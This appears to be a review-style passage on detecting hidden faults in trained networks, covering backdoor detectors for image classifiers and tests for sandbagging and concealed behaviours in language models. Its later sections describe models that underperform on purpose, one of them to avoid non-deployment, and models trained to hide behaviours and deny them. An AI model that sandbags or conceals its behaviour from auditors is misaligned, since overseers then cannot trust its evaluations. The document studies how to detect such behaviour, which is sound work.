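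Ablating these heads barely changed the average preference for the main auxiliary, which rose by 0.2 percentage points with one kind of ablation and fell by 0.7 with the other. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, and accuracy on natural sentences stayed perfect in every network. So the reversal that sign-matching heads produced in the bracket networks isn't a general rule, and the researchers present it only as proof that it can happen. In both tasks, observing heads on natural inputs predicted the learned rule, while ablating them on natural inputs gave little or no sign of it.

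This success depended on input tests. Only the disagreement strings and sentences showed which rule each network had learned, and linking heads to rules required that information. The method also needs a population of networks to establish the link. Small bracket networks take little compute to train by the hundred, but nobody trains hundreds of copies of a frontier language model to see which heads go with which behaviors. Once a tester has thought of both rules, running a few hundred disagreement strings is simpler and more accurate than inspecting heads. Predicting a rule from a network's internals is most useful when the tester can't think of an input that would separate the two rules, or can't label the answers.

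### Checking whether an answer came by the usual route

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a language model's answer to a given input is correct, including on unfamiliar kinds of input. They argue that the most reliable signals are the internal variables the model actually uses to reach its answers, which they find by intervening on the model.

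Most of their experiments use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, on five tasks:

- picking the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, a version of the names task from GPT-2 small;
- judging whether a price lies between two bounds;
- naming the country of a city;
- answering multiple-choice exam questions;
- obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter.

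For each task, they start from a simplified account of how the model solves it, taken from earlier research. In the account for the city task, the city determines a country variable, which determines the answer. They then search for the part of the activations that holds this variable. They use the same rotation idea as with the mixing and copying networks, looking for directions in a layer along which patching changes the answer as the account predicts.

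Their first method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from a run on the new input and patches it into runs on other inputs that the model is known to get right. Suppose the model says that Nagoya is in Japan. The experimenter copies the country variable from that run into runs on Lima, Oslo and so on. If the answers all turn to "Japan", then "Japan" came through the usual route and is probably right. If they don't, it came from somewhere else and deserves suspicion. Let $x$ be the new input, $V$ the variable, and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ the known inputs. Then

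$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\,M_{V \leftarrow V(x)}(x_i) = y_i\,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the answer that the simplified account predicts after the patch, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the city task every $y_i$ is simply the model's own answer to $x$. In the names task the variable is a position, first or second, so $y_i$ is whichever name stands in that position in $x_i$.

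The second method, value probing, takes less compute. Huang and colleagues train a simple classifier on inputs the model gets right, to read the variable's value from the activations. On a new input, the score is the classifier's highest probability. A low score means the activation lies between the familiar values or far from all of them.

They compared both methods with the model's confidence in its words and with a probe, a classifier trained on activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The test sets held equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the score is again AUROC. The results on familiar inputs were mixed. Counterfactual simulation was almost perfect on the names task (0.999 against 0.935 for confidence), the probe did better on prices (0.955 against 0.907), and confidence did slightly better on the exam questions (0.810 against 0.785).

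The gap between the methods appeared on the ten shifted versions of the tasks. Huang and colleagues made changes such as adding typos, switching languages and rewording the prompts, which lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. When they changed the currency in the price task, the probe at the end of the prompt fell from 0.955 to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. When they replaced the American names with Chinese ones, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and the best confidence measure scored 0.767. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten shifted settings and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

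In one variation on the city task, counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence measures grew as the model did worse. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another. The model was right 89% of the time with Vietnamese examples, but only 72% with Surinamese ones. The best confidence measure fell from 0.933 to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.931. Presumably some of the wrong answers copied the country of the examples. Such an answer wouldn't depend on the variable for the queried city, so patching that variable wouldn't reproduce it.

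### Do the two results conflict?

The two approaches mostly answer different questions. The bracket researchers predicted which rule a network would follow on strings it had not yet seen, using only its attention on natural strings. Huang and colleagues start with the new input and the model's answer to it, then predict whether that answer is right. Their method can check a particular run, but it can't forecast how a model will treat inputs that nobody has written down.

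They do conflict on one general claim. Huang and colleagues explain their results by claiming that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behaviour. The sign-matching heads are not quite a counterexample, because they do affect the output, although they push it away from the rule that their presence predicts. The heads in the question-forming networks are a better counterexample, since they predicted the rule but ablating them had no effect. Even this isn't decisive, because self-repair could have hidden the heads' contribution.

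A strong causal effect isn't enough for prediction either. Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly under patching but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes these early values properly whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An experimenter who chose the variable by its causal effect alone could pick one of these activations.

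The two results also differ partly because the interventions differ. Flattening all attention shows only whether the network can do the task without it. Counterfactual simulation tests for a specific changed answer, which few wrong mechanisms would produce by accident, but it requires a good account of the mechanism first. The exam questions cover dozens of subjects and share only the mechanism for choosing a position among the options, so counterfactual simulation lost its lead there on familiar inputs. When a network might be using either a counting rule or a nesting rule, the tester also lacks a good account, because the mechanism is what the test is meant to find.

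### Larger models

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to rank 48 image classifiers by how well they would do on an unseen style of picture. Their main dataset contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained each network on three styles and tested it on the fourth. For each kind of object, they extracted a circuit, the small set of units and connections that produces the network's decision. Their score is higher when a network's circuit for dogs, for example, stays similar across the training styles and differs from its circuits for other objects.

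This score ranked the networks much as their accuracy on the unseen style did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. Comparing activations instead of circuits gave at most 0.58. But the networks differed in their accuracy on the training styles, and that accuracy alone gave 0.73. Each of the 48 networks also had a different recipe of architecture, training objective and regularisation, so the circuits may partly reflect the recipe. In the bracket networks, the recipe was the best predictor as long as it was familiar.

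Evidence from language models in ordinary use is less encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and tested explanations of them by editing the prompt and running the model again. AI agents had to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This task is close to the bracket problem, since both involve predicting what a model will do on an input without having seen its answer. The bracket researchers, though, had 270 networks to compare and a short list of candidate rules, whereas Karvonen and colleagues studied whatever unexpected behaviours they found.

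## Can stimulating neurons tell a backdoored image classifier from a clean one?

Scanning an image classifier for a backdoor is easier in one way than explaining a language model's unexpected behaviour, because the tester knows what kind of fault to look for. In the usual attack, someone stamps a trigger on some training pictures and gives them all the same false label, called the target label. The trained network then gives that label to any picture with the trigger. The tester has the weights and a few clean pictures, but doesn't have the training data or know what the trigger looks like.

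A trigger that works on cats, ships and trucks alike has to outweigh everything else the network has computed about the picture. So the network should have some activations that push the output to the target label whatever the other activations are. Researchers call this a shortcut. If it exists, the tester can trigger it by changing activations directly, using only clean pictures, as setting h to 1 did in the small backdoored network. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers built several detectors on this idea. They tested them mostly on small pictures and against the attacks of those years, so the results only show how well the detectors worked under those conditions.

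### Searching for the trigger from outside

The usual standard of comparison is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that works on inputs. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the network give that label to clean pictures of every kind. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, write the search as

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\; y_t\big) + \lambda |m|$$

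Here $x$ is a clean picture, $t$ is a pattern, and the mask $m$ determines which pixels the pattern replaces ($\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel). The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the network confidently gives the label $y_t$, and the last term penalises large masks. The search uses the weights to work out which pixels to adjust, but it is still an input test because it only runs the unmodified network on altered pictures.

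The target label of a backdoor should need an unusually small patch. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual with an anomaly index, described in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022). The index is the distance between the smallest patch size and the median patch size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. If five labels need patches of size 20, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the median is 100 and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 10 and 20, with a median of 10. The index is then 80/14.8 = 5.4, which counts as a backdoor because it is above 2.

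Qiu and colleagues prove that Neural Cleanse cannot detect a backdoor in a classifier with two labels. If the patches have sizes 20 and 100, the median is 60, both sizes are 40 away from it, and the index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same index, so Neural Cleanse never flags a two-label classifier, backdoored or not.

The search can also settle on the wrong pattern. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran it on a network that labelled any picture containing its trigger, a yellow rectangle, as "airplane". From different random starting points, 60% of the runs produced something close to the rectangle and 40% produced something that looked like a wing. Both patterns push pictures towards "airplane", and the network's outputs don't show which one was planted. Liu and colleagues wanted to use the network's internals to guide the search.

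### Varying one neuron at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation is named after the practice of applying current to a brain and watching the response. The tester runs the network on a clean picture and records the activations in one layer. The tester then varies the value $v$ of one neuron in that layer, holding the others at their recorded values, and records the score $Z_t(v)$ of each label $t$. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has the value 20 on a clean picture, and the target label's score jumps only when the value comes near 70.

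In a ReLU network, $Z_t(v)$ is piecewise linear. Computing every segment exactly takes hours for a large network, so Liu and colleagues sample points instead. They can miss a sharp peak between two samples, so they add more points wherever three consecutive samples do not lie on a straight line.

For each neuron and label, they then compute how far stimulation can raise the label's score above its recorded value $Z_t(v_0)$:

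$$\text{lift}(t) = \min_{\text{pictures not labelled } t}\Big[\max_v Z_t(v) - Z_t(v_0)\Big]$$

The method takes the minimum across pictures because a backdoor has to work on every picture, whereas a neuron for an ordinary feature may raise a label strongly on some pictures and hardly at all on others. A neuron for a feature that two labels share would raise both, so the method ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest lifts across labels. It flags the ten highest-ranked neurons as possible backdoor neurons.

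At this point the method can raise the same kind of false alarm that the dead-unit network caused. Liu and colleagues give an example from a backdoored network that classifies handwritten digits. One harmless neuron and one compromised neuron had similar stimulation curves, so the method flagged both as possibly compromised. But across all the pictures they ran, including those with the trigger, the harmless neuron's activation never rose above 1.8, which is too low to affect the label. The trigger drove the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

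To separate such cases, the method tries to build a patch that produces the suspicious value when added to a picture. It adjusts the patch to raise the suspect neuron's value while keeping the rest of the layer close to normal and the patch small. It does this using 30% of the clean pictures, then stamps the patch on the others. The tester flags the network if the patch sends nearly all of those pictures to one label, and far more of them than patches built from randomly chosen neurons do.

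Liu and colleagues tested this method on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, giving it one clean picture per label. The triggers were patches, faint overlays and two Instagram-style photo filters, and most of the patches covered about 6% of the picture. In almost every group of backdoored networks, the reconstructed triggers changed the classification of nearly all the test pictures, and the lowest group score was 77%. The highest scores in the clean networks were mostly far lower, but they reached 80% for two types of network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures with ten labels. With one picture per label, each of those scores is based on at most ten pictures.

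In the same tests, Neural Cleanse did much worse:

| Pictures available to Neural Cleanse | Patch and overlay triggers found | Filter triggers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One per label | 7 to 33% | 17% |
| Whole training set | 60 to 78% | 17 to 33% |

These ranges cover seven combinations of network and dataset. For the same combinations, Liu and colleagues report a "detection rate" of 97 to 100% for Artificial Brain Stimulation, but that is the average share of pictures that the reconstructed triggers turned to the target label, whereas the rate for Neural Cleanse is the share of networks in which it named the right target label. Trigger size also matters, because the main comparison used triggers near the size at which Neural Cleanse fails. On one type of network, Neural Cleanse found every trigger that covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were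 larger.

The difference in speed is easier to interpret. Neural Cleanse has to search once for every label, which took 50,400 seconds on a 110-layer network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. Stimulating the neurons and building triggers for the suspects took 1,580 seconds.

### Deer antlers and other assumptions

One of the reconstructed "triggers" that scored 80% in a clean network looked like a pair of antlers. Most of the deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and stamping this pattern on other pictures made the network label them "deer". The reconstruction had found a real shortcut in the network and an input that used it, but it could not show that nobody had planted the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a reconstructed pattern already appears in genuine pictures of the target label.

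They had the same difficulty when they scanned 30 networks from a public collection, where nobody knew whether any network had a backdoor. Half of the networks guess a person's age and half guess a person's gender. In one age network, a reconstructed patch sent 88% of 1,000 test pictures to the group aged 25 to 32, while the other fourteen age networks scored between 11 and 57%. They call this network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The highest-scoring gender network reached 86%, but the other gender networks scored between 55 and 83%, so its score is much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

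The method assumes that a single neuron can reveal the backdoor, and that one trigger makes the network assign the same target label to nearly any picture. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning (2020)*, a review, notes that the method would miss a backdoor with several triggers aimed at the same label. Liu and colleagues tried to violate the single-neuron assumption by training networks with an extra penalty that spread the backdoor across many neurons. They still detected all of these networks, but had to build triggers for the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10.

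Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, evaded Artificial Brain Stimulation with a simpler attack. Their trigger works only if a yellow triangle and a red square are both in the picture. They argue that a network can then require several neurons to fire together, as the split network requires both h2 and h3. They could try only this attack on Artificial Brain Stimulation, because the available program worked only on CIFAR-10 and one type of network. Even after they gave Neural Cleanse the correct target label and used it to repair the same network, the trigger still worked on 99.8% of pictures.

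Qiu and colleagues tested the method with a plain white square or triangle that covered about 3.5% of the picture, well within the method's assumptions. It failed when 11% of the training pictures contained the trigger, although the trigger worked almost every time. Liu and colleagues had succeeded at rates of 1%, 9% and 50%, so the rate alone can't explain the failure. The method also failed when Qiu and colleagues allowed only small changes to the backdoored network's weights. They conclude that one or a few neurons rarely carry the whole backdoor.

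They rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined, reversing the ranking in Liu and colleagues' comparison, but it also did badly. They trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large networks on each of two datasets, making eight pairs. Neural Cleanse judged both networks correctly in one pair, flagged both in two and cleared both in five. The gap between its index for the clean version and its index for the backdoored one tended to shrink as the networks got deeper.

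### Small changes to every neuron at once

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, avoided having to guess which neurons matter by changing all of them. Besides its weights $w$, each neuron has a bias $b$, a constant that it adds to the total. They scale neuron $k$'s weights by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, and search for the scalings that do the most damage on a small set of clean pictures $D$:

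$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n}\; \mathcal{L}_{D}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the loss on the clean pictures, and the budget $\epsilon$ limits the relative change to each neuron's weights and bias. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, they can change by at most 40%.

The four small networks with inputs a and b show what this adds. The hidden unit of the backdoored network has weight 1 and bias −3. At the largest natural value, b = 1, the most that the scaling can do is raise the number inside the ReLU to (1 + ε) − 3(1 − ε) = 4ε − 2, which is positive only if ε is above 0.5. Scaling the hidden units and leaving the rest alone gives these outputs:

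| Network, on the natural input b = 1 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | a | a |
| Backdoored | a | a + 4 |
| Dead unit | a | a |
| Split | a | a + 6.8 |

Scaling finds the split network's backdoor because it raises h2 and h3 together and shrinks the threshold their sum must exceed. It doesn't flag the dead-unit network, because multiplying a negative number by a positive one can't make it positive. So in these examples, scaling avoids both errors that came from setting one unit by hand.

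This method misses triggers that only a large change would reveal. A trigger that needed b above 30 instead of 3 would stay hidden until ε reached about 0.94, and changes that large would break most trained networks.

Wu and Wang ran the search on three versions of an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one backdoored with a fixed trigger, and one backdoored with a trigger that changed from picture to picture. At every budget, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one. They assigned the target label in most of their mistakes, although no picture contained a trigger, while the clean network's mistakes tended toward an unrelated label. Wu and Wang attribute this to backdoor neurons that are nearly inactive on clean pictures and that a suitable scaling activates.

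They used this to repair networks, not to detect backdoors, so they report no false-alarm rate and no comparison with Neural Cleanse. They argue that reconstructing a trigger becomes infeasible when the trigger varies with the picture. Their repair method looks for neurons to remove so that the network stays accurate both normally and under the worst scaling. With 500 clean pictures, it cut the success rate of five of six attacks to below 1%, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

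Removing these neurons stops the attack, which is good evidence that they carry the backdoor. But other neurons can be sensitive to scaling too. Against one attack, a quick search with a budget of ε = 0.4 led to the removal of 233 neurons, after which the trigger worked on 0.5% of pictures. A more thorough search with the same budget led to the removal of 296 neurons, but the trigger still worked on 31%. Wu and Wang explain that with a large budget, too many neurons become sensitive for the method to pick out the ones that belong to the backdoor.

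### From neuron noise to a detector

Xu and colleagues turned the same search into a detector called BAN. Repeated searches on the same network gave very different results, so they added a second step. They look for a small mask over the features in the last layer before the output. The mask must keep the features the network needs to label clean pictures correctly, so that the remaining features alone give wrong answers. Then they run the network with the harmful scaling on clean pictures, using only the remaining features. If the wrong answers are mostly the same label, they flag the network.

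Penalizing the mask's size improved detection. An earlier detector, BTI-DBF, also split the features in two but had no such penalty, so its mask could grow until it kept every feature, leaving nothing to inspect. It detected 5 of 20 networks with a simple patch trigger and none of 20 with a translucent image trigger. With the penalty added, it detected 18 of the patch-trigger networks and all 20 of the others.

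Xu and colleagues' main test used CIFAR-10, three types of network and five attacks. It included 20 backdoored networks for each combination of network type and attack, plus 60 clean networks. Two of the attacks use a fixed visible pattern. Of the other three, one warps the picture slightly, one generates a different pattern for each picture and one reduces the colour detail. FeatureRE, Unicorn and the repaired BTI-DBF all try to recover the trigger's effect on the network's features instead of the trigger's pixels.

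| Detector | Clean networks wrongly flagged (of 60) | Fixed-pattern backdoors found (of 120) | Other backdoors found (of 180) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 115 | 43 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 94 | 117 |
| Unicorn | 20 | 104 | 139 |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 9 | 108 | 152 |
| BAN | 0 | 114 | 176 |

Neural Cleanse does as well as BAN on small-patch triggers, the kind it was built for, but BAN does much better on other triggers. Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a better detector, since the three feature-based methods flagged 15 to 33% of the clean networks as backdoored.

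Zero false alarms in 60 clean networks is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%, which matters if backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 downloaded networks have a backdoor. A detector that finds 97% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 97 backdoored networks and 495 clean ones, so about one in six flagged networks would have a backdoor.

BAN relies on a strong shortcut, one that small changes to the neurons can set off and that sends most errors to a single label. Attackers can also aim for a weaker effect. In an attack that shifts every label to the next one, there is no single target, and Xu and colleagues suggest judging each class separately. They also tried two attacks designed to make the features of triggered pictures resemble those of clean ones, and report that BAN withstood both. These are the developers' own tests, and Artificial Brain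 Stimulation also looked much stronger in its developers' tests than in later ones. (How well an attacker could hide a backdoor in principle is a separate, theoretical question.)

### What the reconstructed trigger adds

Artificial Brain Stimulation's final test for a backdoor is an input test. The tester stamps a patch on clean pictures, runs the unmodified network and counts how many labels change. Stimulating the neurons only narrows the search, from every label and every possible patch to ten neurons and the values at which they matter. This takes very little data, which is why ten clean pictures could be enough where Neural Cleanse did badly with the same ten. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences (2021)* describes the reconstructed trigger as a double check on the suspected neuron.

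If the search can't find a patch that produces the suspicious value, the tester doesn't flag the network. This avoids false alarms from hidden pathways that no input can reach. But the search covers only patches and simple filters, so a failed search doesn't show that no trigger exists. A warp of the whole picture could produce the same neuron value, and the search would miss it. The 2021 survey reports that NNoculation, which reconstructs the trigger in another way, did better than both Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation when the attacker could choose any size and position for the trigger.

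BAN has no such restriction because it builds no trigger. This helps explain how it finds the warps and colour changes that Neural Cleanse misses, but it also means that a positive result describes only a network with altered neurons. The result gives the tester no picture to inspect and doesn't prove that any input would have the same effect. BAN raised no false alarms on the 60 clean networks, which suggests that shortcuts that no input can trigger are uncommon in ordinary small classifiers. When Artificial Brain Stimulation works, though, it gives the tester more specific evidence, namely a candidate trigger and a neuron that responds to it.

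Changes to the input can also reveal a shortcut, without changing any neuron or fully reconstructing the trigger. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) compute a small change that makes a network mislabel one picture, then add the same change to other pictures. The change seldom alters the labels of other pictures in a clean network but often does in a backdoored one, because the search tends to find a change that uses the shortcut. On ten small networks trained on pictures of clothing, the transferred changes altered 8% of the labels in the two clean networks and 30 to 81% in the eight backdoored ones. Two clean networks are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but the gap also appeared for two triggers they had designed so that no simple linear rule could tell triggered pictures from clean ones.

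## Can interventions expose hidden behaviour in language models?

Someone scanning an image classifier for a backdoor knows what kind of fault to look for, but a language model can hide almost any behaviour and express it in many different wordings. The closest case among language models is one that scores lower on a test than it could.

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides an ability during a test. AI companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. A developer might make a model underperform on such a test, or the model might underperform on its own because of its training or the situation described in its prompt. A model that hides an ability can give the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

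### Adding random noise

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding random numbers to a model's weights to tell whether it is sandbagging or lacks the ability. A sandbagging model can answer correctly, but something in it suppresses the correct answers. Noise damages both the ability and the suppression. If it disables the suppression before doing much harm to the ability, the score goes up. Suppose a model could get 80% but sandbags at 20%, and some amount of noise disables the sandbagging and reduces the model's ability by a quarter. Its score then rises to 60%. A model that can't do better than 20% has no sandbagging to disable, so its score should fall towards guessing.

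The method resembles the scaling of every neuron that Wu and Wang used on image classifiers, except that the changes are random, so nobody has to search for harmful ones. For each model and test, Tice and colleagues tried 100 strengths of noise with five random draws. They then divided the best score with noise by the score without it:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best score with noise}}{\text{score without noise}}$$

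The best of 500 noisy scores usually beats the original a little by luck, and models doing their best had average ratios of 1.00 to 1.14. When a prompt told the same models to underperform, the ratios ran from 1.18 to 10.29. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not seen in training. Five draws are enough because single draws often work. Even for the model where they worked least often, 61% of single draws gave a higher ratio than any run in which a model was doing its best. If the draws are independent, at least one of the five will succeed 99% of the time.

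Some of these results were easier to get than they look. The ratio of 10.29 comes from a model taking a multiple-choice science test. No score can exceed 100%, so the model scored at most about 10% without noise, while guessing among four options gets 25%. A model can score that far below chance only by identifying the right answers and avoiding them, and a tester can see this from the score alone. Noise that only made its answers random would have raised its score to about 25%, at least 2.5 times its original value.

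The comparison models are also a weakness, because none of them lacked the ability being tested. They were the same models without the instruction to underperform, or with the password that unlocks a hidden ability. The experiments therefore don't test whether a truly weak model's score stays low under noise. Weak models are the hard case for this ratio, since a chance gain of three points on a score of 10% gives 1.3.

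The most realistic test involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights. The model read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well in mathematics. It then got only 66.6% of 30 school problems right, although its instructions asked for maximum performance. Two noisy versions got all 30 right. The unaltered model's written reasoning gave the threshold in the note as the reason for answering wrongly, while the noisy versions never mentioned it. So here too, a tester could have found the sandbagging by reading the output. Tice and colleagues point out that this was their only case of sandbagging without an instruction or special training, and that noise might work less well on harder tasks, where the ability is more fragile.

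### A blind test

A year later, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, set up a harder test as a game between two teams, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which ones were sandbagging. The blue team didn't know how the red team had made the models, but it could compare each one with a small model it knew to be honest. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every honest model.

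In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and read activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, phase one | Phase two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test, a hacking exercise | 93% | 49% |
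| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of the small comparison model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

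Input tests did badly. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, so reading its transcripts turned up nothing suspicious. Changing the prompt raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's, and even prompts unrelated to the task could do so. Yew was the comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the team found its behaviour suspicious, partly because they had expected a more capable model.

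Reading activations worked better. The blue team trained probes to tell a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one. On Cedar, the probes gave high scores across many tests, and later analysis showed higher scores when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had its password. But the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and on Oak they didn't distinguish sandbagging from honest answers at all. The blue team could not tell which signals were reliable and mostly ignored the probes.

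Training was the most effective method. The team repeatedly trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and then retested it, which exposed Cedar. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking exercise, and training on other tasks had not raised Oak's score on it, so they became less suspicious of Oak. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single hacking solution would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging. Training can also improve honest models. Baobab improved by 10 points on a difficult science test, and so did the comparison model on a set of reasoning tasks. Training therefore removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it.

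Taylor and colleagues also tried noise after the game, when they already knew the answers. The average ratio was 1.094 ± 0.116 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 ± 0.076 on tests where it wasn't, so the two groups overlapped heavily. In their tests, models merely prompted to underperform had ratios of about 2, as in the 2024 experiments. Noise also often raised Cedar's score when Cedar had its password and was not sandbagging. They think that, with great effort, noise might have come close to one-example training, but with false alarms.

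The game had one blue team and only ten models, counting an easier practice round, so the percentages are weak evidence about detection in general. It also never tested an intervention blind, because Taylor and colleagues tried only noise.

### Overwriting one direction

Noise is a crude way to remove sandbagging because it affects everything else as well. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for a single direction in the activations that carries sandbagging. They used 48 sandbagging versions of three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each version answers science questions well or badly depending on some other text in the prompt, such as a password.

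At one layer, they averaged the activations over 40 questions in the honest condition, did the same in the sandbagging condition, and took the direction $v$ from the second average to the first. While the model was sandbagging, they then replaced the part of its activation $h$ that lies along $v$ with the honest average $t$:

$$h \mapsto h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

The change leaves everything at right angles to $v$ as it was. Recovery is the fraction of the gap between the honest and sandbagging conditions that the change closes. A model that gets 90% in the honest condition, 10% when sandbagging and 86% after the change has a recovery of 76/80, or 0.95. Thirty-three of the versions had one of three kinds of sandbagging, and in 28 of these a change at one layer gave a recovery of at least 0.7. The median recovery was 0.96.

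The effect of an intervention depends on which layer it changes. On Tan and colleagues' account, early layers write a signal to sandbag along $v$, and a later layer reads it and settles the answer. If the signal is changed too early, later layers write it again. If it is changed too late, the answer is already in the rest of the activation. In one run, some of the writing came after the model had begun to settle its answer. Changing one layer in that run gave a recovery of 0.44, while changing all the layers in the upper two thirds of the network gave 0.95. The layer with the strongest writing, which they measured without intervening, predicted the best layer to change fairly well (correlation 0.84).

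This fails for the other fifteen versions, in which many layers each change the whole activation. Their median recovery was 0.05 or less in all three models. A tester who tried only this intervention would conclude that these versions lacked the ability.

A more basic limitation is that computing $v$ and $t$ requires runs in the honest condition. A tester who has the password can type it and see the score rise, so for now the method explains sandbagging that the tester has already found. Tan and colleagues list building the change without honest runs as an open problem.

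Tan and colleagues' second intervention uses the numbers that a transformer stores for each word in a prompt, which its attention heads use when processing later words. They saved the numbers stored for the password, then inserted them at every layer while the model answered questions without the password in its prompt. All 30 password-locked versions recovered completely, including the 15 that had resisted the other method. They also prove that the computation is the same as if the password were in the prompt, which explains the recovery and makes this intervention equivalent to an input test.

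Numbers saved from a wrong password worked about as well as those saved from the right one when the punctuation around it was the same. By the same proof, typing the wrong password should also have worked. These locks were therefore easier to open from outside than their design suggests, although a tester would still have had to guess the format. Without the punctuation, even the right password recovered only 60 to 70% of the gap.

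### Searching for an unknown behaviour

A tester who suspects sandbagging can check whether an intervention raises the model's score. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) study the harder case, in which the tester doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another flatters the user, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

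An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if a language model judge found the true behaviour among them. The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. Each percentage below comes from 896 runs, 16 for each model.

| What the agent had | Runs that found the behaviour |
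| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and the model continues raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and the model's answers start with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools change the model's input without editing its activations. They helped only when another language model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat (34.5 to 35.0%).

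Five other tools use the model's internals. Two steer the model at layer 40 and show the agent the steered answer beside the normal one. The other three only read activations: sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label; the logit lens, which turns an inner layer's activations into word predictions; and activation oracles, which are language models that describe activations in words.

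The two steering tools work in the same way but had opposite results. One used a direction from answers that start with words likely to bring out a confession. It and the activation oracles were the best internal tools, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The other used a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers, and it was the worst tool of all. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they don't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. These false confessions are similar to the dead unit's false alarm.

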